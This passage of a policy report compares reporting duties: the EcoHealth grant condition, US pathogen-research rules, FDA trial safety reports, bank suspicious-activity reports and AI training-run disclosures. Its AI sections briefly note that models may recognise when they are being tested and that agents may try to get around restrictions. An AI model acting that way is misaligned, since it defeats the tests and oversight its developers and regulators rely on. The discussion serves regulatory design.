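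This trigger looks well designed. Both sides had agreed to the idea in advance, and it did not require anyone to predict a pandemic. NIH explained that reviewers had previously treated a one-log (tenfold) increase as a reason to take a second look at a project, so crossing the threshold would prompt questions without indicating whether the virus was dangerous.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | EcoHealth submits its progress report for Year 4 |
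| June 18, 2018 | NIAID issues the Year 5 award with the one-log condition |
| May 31, 2019 | Year 5 ends |
| July 2019 | EcoHealth starts its Year 5 report in NIH's online system |
| End of September 2019 | The Year 5 report is due |
| April 24, 2020 | NIH terminates the grant |
| July 8, 2020 | NIH reinstates the grant and immediately suspends it |
| July 23, 2021 | NIH tells EcoHealth that the Year 5 report is late |
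| August 3, 2021 | EcoHealth submits the report |

When NIH finally read the Year 5 report, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the one-log benchmark and that EcoHealth should have reported it at once. NIH also told the auditors that it did not believe the experiment was associated with the COVID-19 virus or the pandemic. The auditors did not assess the science themselves.

By then the report could hardly affect anything. The year it described had been over for 26 months, and NIH had suspended the grant almost 13 months earlier. Even an annual report filed on time would have been a poor substitute for immediate notice, because a result from June 2018, the first month of Year 5, could have reached NIH as late as September 2019.

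The department's rules required NIH to follow up on a missing report within 30 days of the due date. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that NIH asked EcoHealth for its missing report for nearly two years, even though that report was the document most likely to contain the results of the experiments. NIH is unlikely to have forgotten the grant, because during those two years it terminated, reinstated and suspended it, and exchanged letters with EcoHealth about its work in Wuhan.

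The auditors agreed with NIH that describing a result in a progress report is not immediate notification, but they found that NIH had never explained what "immediately" meant or how EcoHealth should give notice. They recommended that NIH define the process and the timeline, and NIH agreed to do so within 90 days. NIH had already imposed stricter terms on EcoHealth in August 2022, including progress reports twice a year and inspections of partner laboratories every six months, and had ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant. In January 2025, more than five years after the report fell due, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

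### EcoHealth's account

EcoHealth disputed the main findings in a December 2022 reply to the auditors. It said that staff had written the Year 5 report and uploaded it in July 2019, before the deadline. But NIH had just renewed the grant for five more years, and the renewal locked EcoHealth out of the system before it could officially submit the report. EcoHealth said that NIH did not answer its questions or return its calls. Because NIH allowed the work to continue and nobody asked for the report, staff assumed they had complied. When NIH did ask, EcoHealth submitted the report within 11 days, although it said that NIH staff had to intervene to get around the lockout.

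The auditors confirmed that NIH's system showed a draft from July 2019 and that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report late that month. But they found no evidence that the draft was fully uploaded or that EcoHealth had told NIH about trouble with the system.

EcoHealth also said it had already reported the experiment. It said the Year 5 results followed up on an experiment in its Year 4 report, which it had submitted on time and emailed to NIH in April 2018. It discussed its work on a call with NIH that July, and says nobody at NIH commented on the results until well after the grant's termination in 2020. It added that the award document did not contain the phrase "immediately notify" and set no time limit. The auditors replied that the document did require immediate notice.

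NIH said it could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. In November 2021 it asked for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute but had received no reply by the time of the audit. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had told it 18 months earlier to stop paying the institute, and that political tension had by then largely cut off contact between the scientists.

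Both accounts reflect poorly on NIH. If EcoHealth is right, NIH had the result in April 2018 but nobody recognised its importance, so the timely filing made no difference. If NIH is right, it did not receive the result until August 2021, partly because it had not asked for it.

Finally, EcoHealth disputed the measurement. It argued that virologists normally measure growth by the amount of infectious virus, whereas this experiment had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, some of which come from dead or incomplete virus. It also said that the modified viruses were ahead only at the earliest stage and that there was no significant difference by the end. The experiment had used few animals, and nobody had repeated it.

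These points are scientifically reasonable and may be correct. But EcoHealth was making them in 2021 and 2022, and the condition was meant to let NIH consider such questions during the experiments. The wording was partly at fault, because it gave a number and a comparison strain but apparently did not specify how or when in the experiment to measure growth, or how certain the result had to be. In the invented example, a virus that was 15 times ahead at first and level by the end would have met the condition on one reading but not on another.

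It also mattered that EcoHealth was the first to judge whether its own partner's result met the condition, because a yes would have interrupted the work and perhaps led to a departmental review. A safer rule would require the researcher to report any result that might meet the benchmark and let the funder interpret it. That would produce more false alarms, but for a single grant, handling them would take a few emails and a telephone call.

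### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that merged the dual-use rules with the review of enhanced pathogens. It lengthened the list of agents and relaxed the requirement that a pandemic pathogen be "highly" transmissible and virulent. Researchers would still identify their own projects, and institutional committees and funding agencies would still review them. Institutions were to follow the policy from May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

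The replacement took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, uses an assessment of risk instead of the list of agents. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that could have such an outcome may receive funding only after a new independent board reviews it. The board should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

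Several provisions address weaknesses that the two 2023 audits identified. The board must name its members and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Every applicant for federal life-sciences funding must state in writing whether the proposed work falls under the policy, and the board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. A researcher or institution that answers falsely can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. If a project already under way may meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

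A 24-hour limit is much better than an undefined "immediately", but the event that starts the 24 hours is now harder to identify. The EcoHealth condition depended on a growth ratio, whereas the new duty depends on a judgement that the research may meet a broad definition, including its consequences for society. The policy improves somewhat on "reasonably anticipated" by defining an outcome as "potential" if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experts could still disagree about what is trivial, and a scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected results can lose funding for up to five years.

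The new policy also gives scientists more reason to stay silent. Under the EcoHealth condition, reporting a result would have led to a discussion and perhaps a review, and the work might then have continued. Under the new policy, a scientist who reports that a project has become dangerous gain-of-function research is reporting that the government may no longer fund it. The 25% audit does little to counter this, because it checks what applicants said in their proposals. For a project that the board never reviewed, the duty during the work depends largely on the scientist's own continuing assessment, and an institution would have to watch closely to notice if that assessment was wrong.

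ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness agency, describes the result as "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the debate. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told the same reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research.

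The 2025 suspensions suggest how broad such a rule can be. Huxiu reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody studies also stopped. Under the 2017 framework, the department had received three proposals in almost five years, and the framework may well have missed some that mattered. The broader order covered many more projects within months, but a large share of them do not look like they could plausibly cause a pandemic.

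Funding agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their committees. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the review process exist. Most private research remains outside the policy's requirements. An institution that takes federal life-sciences money must report each year any risky work it does with other funding, but the policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping such research everywhere would require legislation.

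### Virus growth and model capability

The closest AI equivalent of the growth measurement would be a capability test on a checkpoint, with a notification due if the score passed an agreed level. Defining that level as a ratio to an earlier checkpoint's score would probably be a mistake. A model that went from solving 2% of a set of hacking tasks to solving 20% would have improved tenfold but might still be of little use to an attacker. A rise from 60% to 95% is less than twofold and might matter far more. A fixed score on a named test would be easier to interpret, although it would go out of date as tests became too easy.

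The developer and the regulator could also have nearly the same argument as in the EcoHealth case. A developer whose checkpoint had exceeded the agreed score might object that it did so only with special tools, or only in its best attempt out of fifty, or that the improvement disappeared when staff reran the test. The condition would therefore need to specify the tools, the number of attempts and how to combine their results. It would also need to specify how often to test, since a developer could otherwise avoid triggering the condition by not testing.

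AI test results are much easier to check than laboratory results, because a developer can save the checkpoint and let someone else run the same test on the same model. NIH instead needed notebooks from a laboratory in another country, and EcoHealth could not get them. A regulator with access to the saved checkpoint could settle many disputes about a score within days, though repeating the test would not solve the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

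The lesson about late filings may be the easiest to apply. No part of the EcoHealth grant stopped automatically when EcoHealth missed the deadline for its Year 5 report. EcoHealth says that NIH had renewed the grant two months before the deadline and that the renewal prevented it from filing. Under the merger rules, by contrast, companies that have not filed may not close their deal, so they have a strong reason to make sure the government has the form. NIH could have created a similar incentive by withholding the next year's money until it had the report. Private investors pay for most frontier training, so an AI regulator usually has no grant to withhold and would need a statute that lets it penalise late filings.

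## Clinical-trial safety reports and bank reports of suspicious activity

NIH lost track of one late report. By contrast, companies send enormous numbers of reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, and to the Treasury bureau that collects reports from banks. Officials at both agencies have to find the few that matter. FDA staff have measured how few matter in one field of medicine, and an economist has worked out why a sensible bank might file reports that it knows to be nearly worthless.

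### What a drug company must report, and when

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States (the trial's "sponsor") first sends FDA an investigational new drug application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the application takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA clears it sooner or imposes a clinical hold, an order that keeps the trial from starting. Doctors may not give anyone the drug until the application takes effect. FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* still included this rule in January 2025.

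As with a merger, the trial can go ahead if FDA does not object during the pause. The pause fits more naturally before a trial, though, because the danger to patients starts with the first dose, and FDA's reviewers can examine animal tests before then. A regulator at the equivalent point in an AI project, before pretraining begins, would have only the developer's plans and its results from smaller models.

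Once the trial is running, the current rule, in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires the sponsor to send expedited safety reports. The sponsor has 15 calendar days to tell FDA and every doctor testing the drug about a potential serious risk, counted from when it decides that the information qualifies for reporting. If a reaction is unexpected and either fatal or life-threatening, the limit is 7 days from when the sponsor first receives the information. A sponsor that is slow to decide whether information qualifies therefore gets more time under the 15-day limit, although the rule requires it to review safety information promptly.

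Many of these reports describe something that happened to one patient. Such an event has to meet three criteria:

- It is serious, meaning that it involves death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity, a birth defect or something comparable.
- It is unexpected, meaning that the investigator brochure (the sponsor's summary of what the drug is known to do) does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. If the brochure mentions raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected.
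- It is suspected, meaning that some evidence suggests the drug caused it.

The last criterion causes most of the problems. People in cancer trials are already very ill, and many will be hospitalized or die whatever drug they take.

### The 2015 audit

Between 2006 and 2014, FDA's cancer and blood-disease office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year, or about 70 every working day. Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues checked a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 against the rule and judged 22 of them (14%) informative (*The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, 2016). Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 20%.

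Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, explains where the figure of 22 comes from. Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that doctors would expect in patients with that disease, so FDA could learn nothing about the drug from a single case.

Meredith Chuk, an FDA medical officer who co-wrote the study, described the other failures at a 2017 cancer conference. According to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017), 54% of the uninformative reports concerned effects already in the drug's safety information, and in 50% the sponsor had not said whether it thought the drug was responsible. Chuk's main complaint was that "valid safety signals are much more difficult to detect" among so many uninformative reports. These reports also take up the time of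 the doctors running trials and the ethics boards that oversee them.

A report counted as "informative" if it belonged in the expedited system, which is a fairly generous standard. The published figures do not show how many reports led FDA to change or stop a trial, but the share relevant to such decisions was presumably lower than 14%.

### Judging cause before reporting

FDA had already tried to fix this. In a rule published in September 2010, it told sponsors to report an event only if there was evidence that the drug had caused it, and described what would count as evidence. One case is enough if the event is rare and drugs are a well-known cause, as with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or a few cases may be enough if the event is uncommon among the patients in the trial, such as a torn tendon. For events that are common anyway, the sponsor has to pool the cases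 and check whether they occur more often among patients taking the drug than in a comparison group.

Pooling cases before reporting them could reduce the number of reports a sponsor sends. Suppose 1,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo, with 12 heart attacks in the drug group and 11 in the placebo group. A sponsor that reports every case would send 23 reports, none very informative, while one that pools them would send none, because the groups barely differ. If the numbers were 30 and 11, the pooled analysis would lead to one report, which would be more alarming than 41 separate ones.

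The rule also made the sponsor responsible for judging whether the drug caused an adverse event, since the sponsor, unlike the doctor treating one patient, sees results from all its trials. FDA officials predicted better reports and fewer useless ones, but Jarow and colleagues found that the number of reports per application rose slightly after the change.

They blamed legal liability, differences between countries' rules and uncertainty about when pooled results are worrying enough to report. A sponsor that withholds a report and turns out to be wrong may have to defend that decision in court, while filing an unnecessary report does it little harm. The rule says that filing is not an admission that the drug caused harm, which may reassure a sponsor about the reports it sends but doesn't address its liability for the ones it withholds.

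Differences between countries' reporting rules have persisted since the audit. Ball explains in *A Better Safety Reporting Process for Regulatory Authorities Worldwide* that European regulators want a report of every individual case in which either the sponsor or the treating doctor suspects the treatment caused harm, because they worry that a real danger could be missed. The FDA wants only the cases in which the sponsor itself sees evidence that the treatment was the cause. A company running one trial on both continents has to maintain two procedures, and it may find it simpler to send every report to everyone. British trial staff interviewed for *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making* also described inconsistencies between sponsors and between regulators.

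Pooling also has a scientific drawback. Someone has to see which patients got the drug to compare the groups, and trials normally hide this from the people running them so that it cannot bias their judgement.

Even so, the 2010 rule seems to work where sponsors follow it. Chuk said that sponsors who had invested in following it had seen a "drastic reduction" in the number of reports they sent. FDA staff had been contacting other sponsors one at a time with examples of their uninformative reports.

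FDA published final guidance on the rule in December 2012 and replaced that guidance in December 2025. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the agency revised a 2021 draft of the new version to reduce the need to reveal who received the drug when pooling data, and to add advice for small trials and rare diseases. The guidance is not binding. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a central principle is that the sponsor should monitor safety systematically across its whole development program.

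The format of these reports may matter just as much. *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that sponsors used to send them as PDF files, which FDA called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review. Since April 1, 2026, FDA has required commercial sponsors to send them as structured data. Officials can now sort and count the reports by computer, but sponsors can still send useless ones just as easily. FDA could repeat the 2015 audit to learn whether the share of informative reports has improved.

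### Suspicious activity reports

American banks file two main kinds of report under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. They must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The rule is simple, so criminals avoid it by splitting a large deposit into several smaller ones. So since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on anything that looks to them like a possible crime. The government left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not plan around it and banks would have to keep learning what money laundering looks like.

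Suspicious activity reports (SARs) go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also cites FinCEN, shows SAR filings growing too but gives a lower figure of 4.1 million for the calendar year, 2.19 million of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions. The fiscal and calendar years overlap by nine months, so the difference in dates probably doesn't fully explain the gap of 700,000, and the totals may count different things.

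It is much harder to say how many of these reports anyone uses, because the official figures mostly give the share of investigations that involved reports, not the share of reports that were used. The IRS's criminal investigation arm found Bank Secrecy Act filings on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases it opened in fiscal 2025. A filing prompted the investigation in 11.7% of cases, and about nine in ten of those filings were SARs. At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism had links to SARs or currency transaction reports.

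These percentages show that investigators value the database, but not what share of the reports is worth having. If 5,000 investigations a year each drew on ten different SARs, every investigator could truthfully call the reports useful even though 99% of them went unused.

According to FBI figures, suspects in the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,100 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total. This share doesn't measure how many reports were used, because hundreds of other agencies search the same database and the FBI may not have read every report that named one of its suspects.

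FinCEN also surveyed people who search the database. Of about 1,400 who replied, 91% found the information valuable, and 86% said it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the response rate was low and that it did not check whether people who didn't reply differed from those who did. People who rarely find anything useful are probably less likely to reply.

Surveys of banks could show how often investigators followed up with them about a report, but agents can find, read and use a report without contacting the bank. A low follow-up rate would therefore understate use, while FinCEN's survey of satisfied searchers probably overstates it.

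### Why a bank might report everything

The economist Előd Takáts built the first formal model of this system. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, named the problem after the boy in the fable whose neighbours stopped believing him. The model follows a single payment, which might be money laundering:

1. The bank pays to examine the payment and gets a rough signal, high or low, of how suspicious it is.
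2. The bank files a report or does not. A short form cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether a report exists.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate, depending on whether it has received a report.
4. If the government proves that a payment was laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine. It pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

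The last step makes the incentives lopsided. The bank can never be completely sure that a payment is innocent, so it will report even one with a low signal if

chance of laundering given a low signal × chance the government uncovers it × fine > cost of filing.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of payments are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The chance that a payment is laundering is then 8.3% if the signal is high and 0.11% if it is low. If the bank reports only high signals, its reports are useful to an investigator because a reported payment is about eight times as likely to be laundering as an average payment.

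Now suppose that filing costs $100 and that the government uncovers 0.5% of the laundering that banks fail to report. The bank starts reporting low signals as well once the fine exceeds

$100 ÷ (0.00112 × 0.005) ≈ $17.8 million.

Above that level, the bank reports every payment, so the chance that a reported payment is laundering falls back to 1%, the same as before the bank did any work. In the model, prosecutions drop to the rate expected with no reports, and society is worse off than it would be without them because it has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

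Fines can also be too low. If examining each payment costs $5, and the bank spends another $100 on each of the 10.8% of payments with a high signal, it spends an average of $15.80 per payment. This avoids a fine on 0.0045% of payments, so monitoring is worth its cost to the bank only if the fine is at least about $350,000 ($15.80 ÷ 0.000045). When the fine is between the two limits, the bank monitors carefully and reports selectively.

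The model also implies that fines on banks should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A more worried government investigates harder and is more likely to discover a missed report, so the same fine becomes a stronger threat. Takáts thought that the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, was wrong to raise fines. Besides lower fines, he proposed a fine-free period for banks with good records and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank consider how each extra report devalues the others, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

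### Evidence for and against the model

FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

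This fits the model, but it is a short national trend with many possible causes. Investigators may have had other priorities after 2001. Prosecutions had already started falling before FinCEN issued its first such fine, although other penalties for laundering had been rising since 1996.

Evidence from Italy is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened in some way, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. But Masciandaro, dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied Italian reporting after banks began to tailor their checks to risk, and found that banks sacrificed accuracy for deterrence and were likely to "cry wolf".

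These findings can be reconciled. In Takáts's model, penalties can be too low as well as too high, so pressure on a bank that has been neglecting its monitoring should produce better reports. An inspector can also examine how the bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for failing to report one suspicious payment mainly encourages it to report everything. Excessive reporting seems to depend a good deal on what the regulator punishes.

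By that standard, American policy is hard to judge. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, far above the 2004 total even after adjusting for inflation, and the number of SARs kept rising. FinCEN also says it is modernising the system, and Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* notes that it credits its deregulatory efforts with $10 billion in savings. That figure measures what companies no longer have to spend and gives little indication of whether the remaining reports are any better. FinCEN has also proposed a rule to pay and protect whistleblowers, which could bring in information that a bank's management would rather not report.

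### Limited time to read

The cost of too many reports is easiest to see with small, invented numbers. An office receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 matter, and its staff have time to read 100. If they cannot tell the reports apart without reading them, they find on average

20 × (100 ÷ 1,000) = 2.

Now suppose that a filter passes only 200 of the reports and keeps 16 of the 20 that matter. The same staff, reading 100 of the 200, find on average

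16 × (100 ÷ 200) = 8.

The filter has thrown away four important reports, and the office still finds four times as many as before. With so little reading time, even a poor filter helps. It would do better than no filter as long as it kept more than 4 of the 20. The advantage disappears as reading time grows:

| Reports the staff can read | Found without the filter | Found with the filter |
|---|---|---|
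| 100 | 2 | 8 |
| 200 | 4 | 16 |
| 500 | 10 | 16 |
| 800 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 16 |

Who filters the reports also matters. FDA's 2010 rule leaves the filtering to the sponsor, which knows the most but has a stake in the result. An event that the sponsor leaves out may not reach FDA until the sponsor's annual safety report. If the agency instead collects every report and filters them by computer, it keeps the four rejected reports and can go back to them. FDA's switch to structured data makes this more practical, but companies still have to write all 1,000 reports.

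Police and tax investigators usually search SARs for a particular name or account rather than reading them at random. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Guy Ficco, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, described the filings as "essential puzzle pieces" in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. So a report that nobody opens in its first year might still connect a suspect to an account several years later, when an investigator has a reason to look.

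Investigators reviewed 16,172 Bank Secrecy Act reports, an average of 437 per case, in 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards. These cases are not typical, but they show that many reports of little interest separately can be valuable together.

The argument is strongest when the aim is to prosecute a crime and much weaker when the aim is to prevent a loss. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, for example, helps victims of online fraud by quickly passing financial intelligence to other countries' authorities. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals covering $362.6 million in reported losses, and its partners froze about half of the money. The same information found three years later might still help convict the thief, but the money would probably be gone.

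FinCEN also asks banks, on behalf of law enforcement agencies, whether they hold accounts for particular suspects. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses. Like a second request in a merger, this concentrates the work on cases where an official already has a reason to ask.

### A dozen filers

An AI regulator would start near the bottom of the table, with only a few dozen filings a year from perhaps a dozen developers. At that volume, telling developers to hold back their weaker reports would lose information and save the regulator almost no time.

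A badly designed duty could still produce too many reports. Developers now run models as agents and monitor what they do, and a law that required a report of every odd action would soon put the regulator in the same position as FDA's cancer office in 2015. The 2010 remedy would suit that case. The developer could report how often a checkpoint tried to get around a restriction in a fixed set of tasks, and compare that rate with an earlier model's, instead of reporting each attempt. FDA's rule similarly requires sponsors to report a clinically important increase in the rate of a known serious reaction.

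The larger danger with ordinary filings is that they contain nothing useful. Takáts's reasoning also applies within a single document. If the law punishes a developer only for leaving out a risk, its lawyers will list every risk they can imagine in the same cautious language, and the regulator will have no way to pick out the one that worries the engineers. Takáts saw the same tendency in product warnings and company accounts, and cited a finding that the average annual report of a large American company grew from 16 pages in 1950 to 126 in 2000. FDA partly guards against this by requiring each safety report to identify earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the significance of the new one in light of them, which is hard to do with boilerplate.

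His advice to reduce fines applies less well to AI developers. In his model, banks report honestly on other people's crimes, so strong penalties only distort their reports. An AI developer would be reporting on itself and might prefer to say nothing, as the government alleges KKR did with its merger documents. Drug sponsors also report on themselves, yet they report too much, probably because one more safety report rarely stops a trial, while concealing a danger could be ruinous. A developer whose filing might halt a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have a much stronger motive to keep it vague.

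## What a developer knows at each stage of a training run

A developer can report only what it knows at the time. Before training, it knows its plans in detail but can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. It learns more about the model over the following months, but by then a regulator can influence fewer decisions.

### Before training starts

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before and during training where appropriate. This requires a plan for the run and a forecast of the result, and the plan is much more reliable.

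A developer is most certain of what it has already bought or decided, such as the cluster's location, owner and number of chips, and the data the model will train on. A government can check some of this for itself. Belfield notes that satellite data can reveal a data centre's gas turbines or its connection to a power plant, and that a one-gigawatt cluster is really only economical for frontier training. Dates are less certain, because work can pause, as it did on GPT-6 Astra, and a run with a serious bug may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

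A description of the training data can point to a particular danger months before any test could. If the data include biological sequences, the finished model may have biological abilities that could do harm as well as good, and a government testing body that knows this early has time to find specialists. A cyber agency that wants to help protect the model weights needs to know the developer's current level of security before the run begins, because improvements take time. The research organisation RAND grades this protection from level 1 to level 5, and reaching level 5 would mean more vetting of staff and tighter limits on access to hardware and software.

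The capability forecast is the least reliable item. It is based on small experiments and earlier models, and Belfield accepts that even the best efforts will miss some surprises. An official could still use the forecast later by comparing it with the model's actual capabilities.

### Chips and interruptions

During pretraining, the developer's systems constantly record how many chips are working and how fast. The developer can use these figures to calculate the FLOP used so far. A change in either figure can shift the date on which the run crosses a compute threshold. If the hypothetical 100,000-chip cluster described earlier ran at 30% of its rated speed instead of 40%, it would pass 10^26 FLOP ten days later, on day 39.

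Interruptions are just as easy to record, but most don't matter to a regulator. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of pretraining on a cluster of about 16,000 chips. The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of the stops were unplanned, about eight a day. Meta traced roughly 78% of the unplanned stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training still made progress more than 90% of the time. A duty to report every interruption would produce hundreds of notices about hardware faults. A deliberate stop for safety reasons, like OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in summer 2026, is rare and worth reporting.

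### Loss and scaling laws

During pretraining, developers watch the loss more closely than any other number. It measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a test set. If a model assigns probabilities of 50% and 25% to two correct tokens, its losses are 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. Some researchers instead report the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

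As compute grows, loss falls according to a scaling law:

L(C) = L0 + aC^(−b)

- L(C) is the loss of a model after training with compute C.
- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- a is a positive constant that sets the size of the rest of the loss.
- b is a positive constant that sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows.

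The term aC^(−b) is the reducible loss. As an illustration, if b were 0.05, doubling the compute would multiply the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), a fall of about 3.4%. If L0 were 0.50 and the current loss 0.80, that would bring the loss down to about 0.79. Halving the reducible loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

A developer finds L0, a and b by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

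Loss is therefore an easy way to check a run in progress. The developer could state the expected loss in advance and report any large departure from it. A loss well above the forecast usually means a fault in the run, while one well below it suggests a stronger model than planned, which would be a good reason to run the dangerous-capability tests earlier.

### Why a smooth curve hides particular abilities

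A regulator cannot use the forecast loss to predict when the model will learn to break into a bank's network, partly because the loss is an average over every token in the test set. Suppose that one token in 100,000 relates to writing attack code, and that the model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 1. That is a very large improvement, but it lowers the overall loss by only 0.00002, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

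Long tasks cause a separate problem, because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If it completes each step correctly 90% of the time, it will finish a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. At 98% per step it will finish about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. Anyone who tested only the whole task would see what looked like a sudden new ability, even though the single steps had improved steadily.

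The less accurate of two models can even have the lower, and therefore better, loss. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 1% on the tenth. Model B gives it 70% on seven and 40% on three. Model A gets nine right and model B only seven, but A's loss is 0.92 and B's is 0.52, because confident mistakes raise loss sharply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the general point that a more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy rises enough to match.

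### Forecasting test scores

Researchers have tried to close this gap by predicting test scores from compute, loss or the results of small models. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks to models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the whole set and 18 points for individual tasks. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia et al., 2024) first predicted a model's loss on each task and then converted the loss to a score. Its predictions came within 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

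A regulator usually cares about individual dangerous tasks, where forecast errors are largest. If the agreed level on a hacking test were 50% and the developer forecast 40%, an average error of 18 points would make it unclear whether the model would reach that level. Small models also tend to score zero on dangerous tasks, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from. An early forecast is good enough for deciding which testers to reserve, but it would be a poor basis for refusing permission to train.

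### OpenAI's loss record

Until November 2026, outsiders had little of this information about the leading companies' models. Pachocki then published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. He hopes developers will agree on common limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main figures, which OpenAI measured on its internal source code. The third column below converts each loss to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

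| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Usable step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

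The changes in the third column look tiny compared with those in the fourth. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear in the next range, and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them today.

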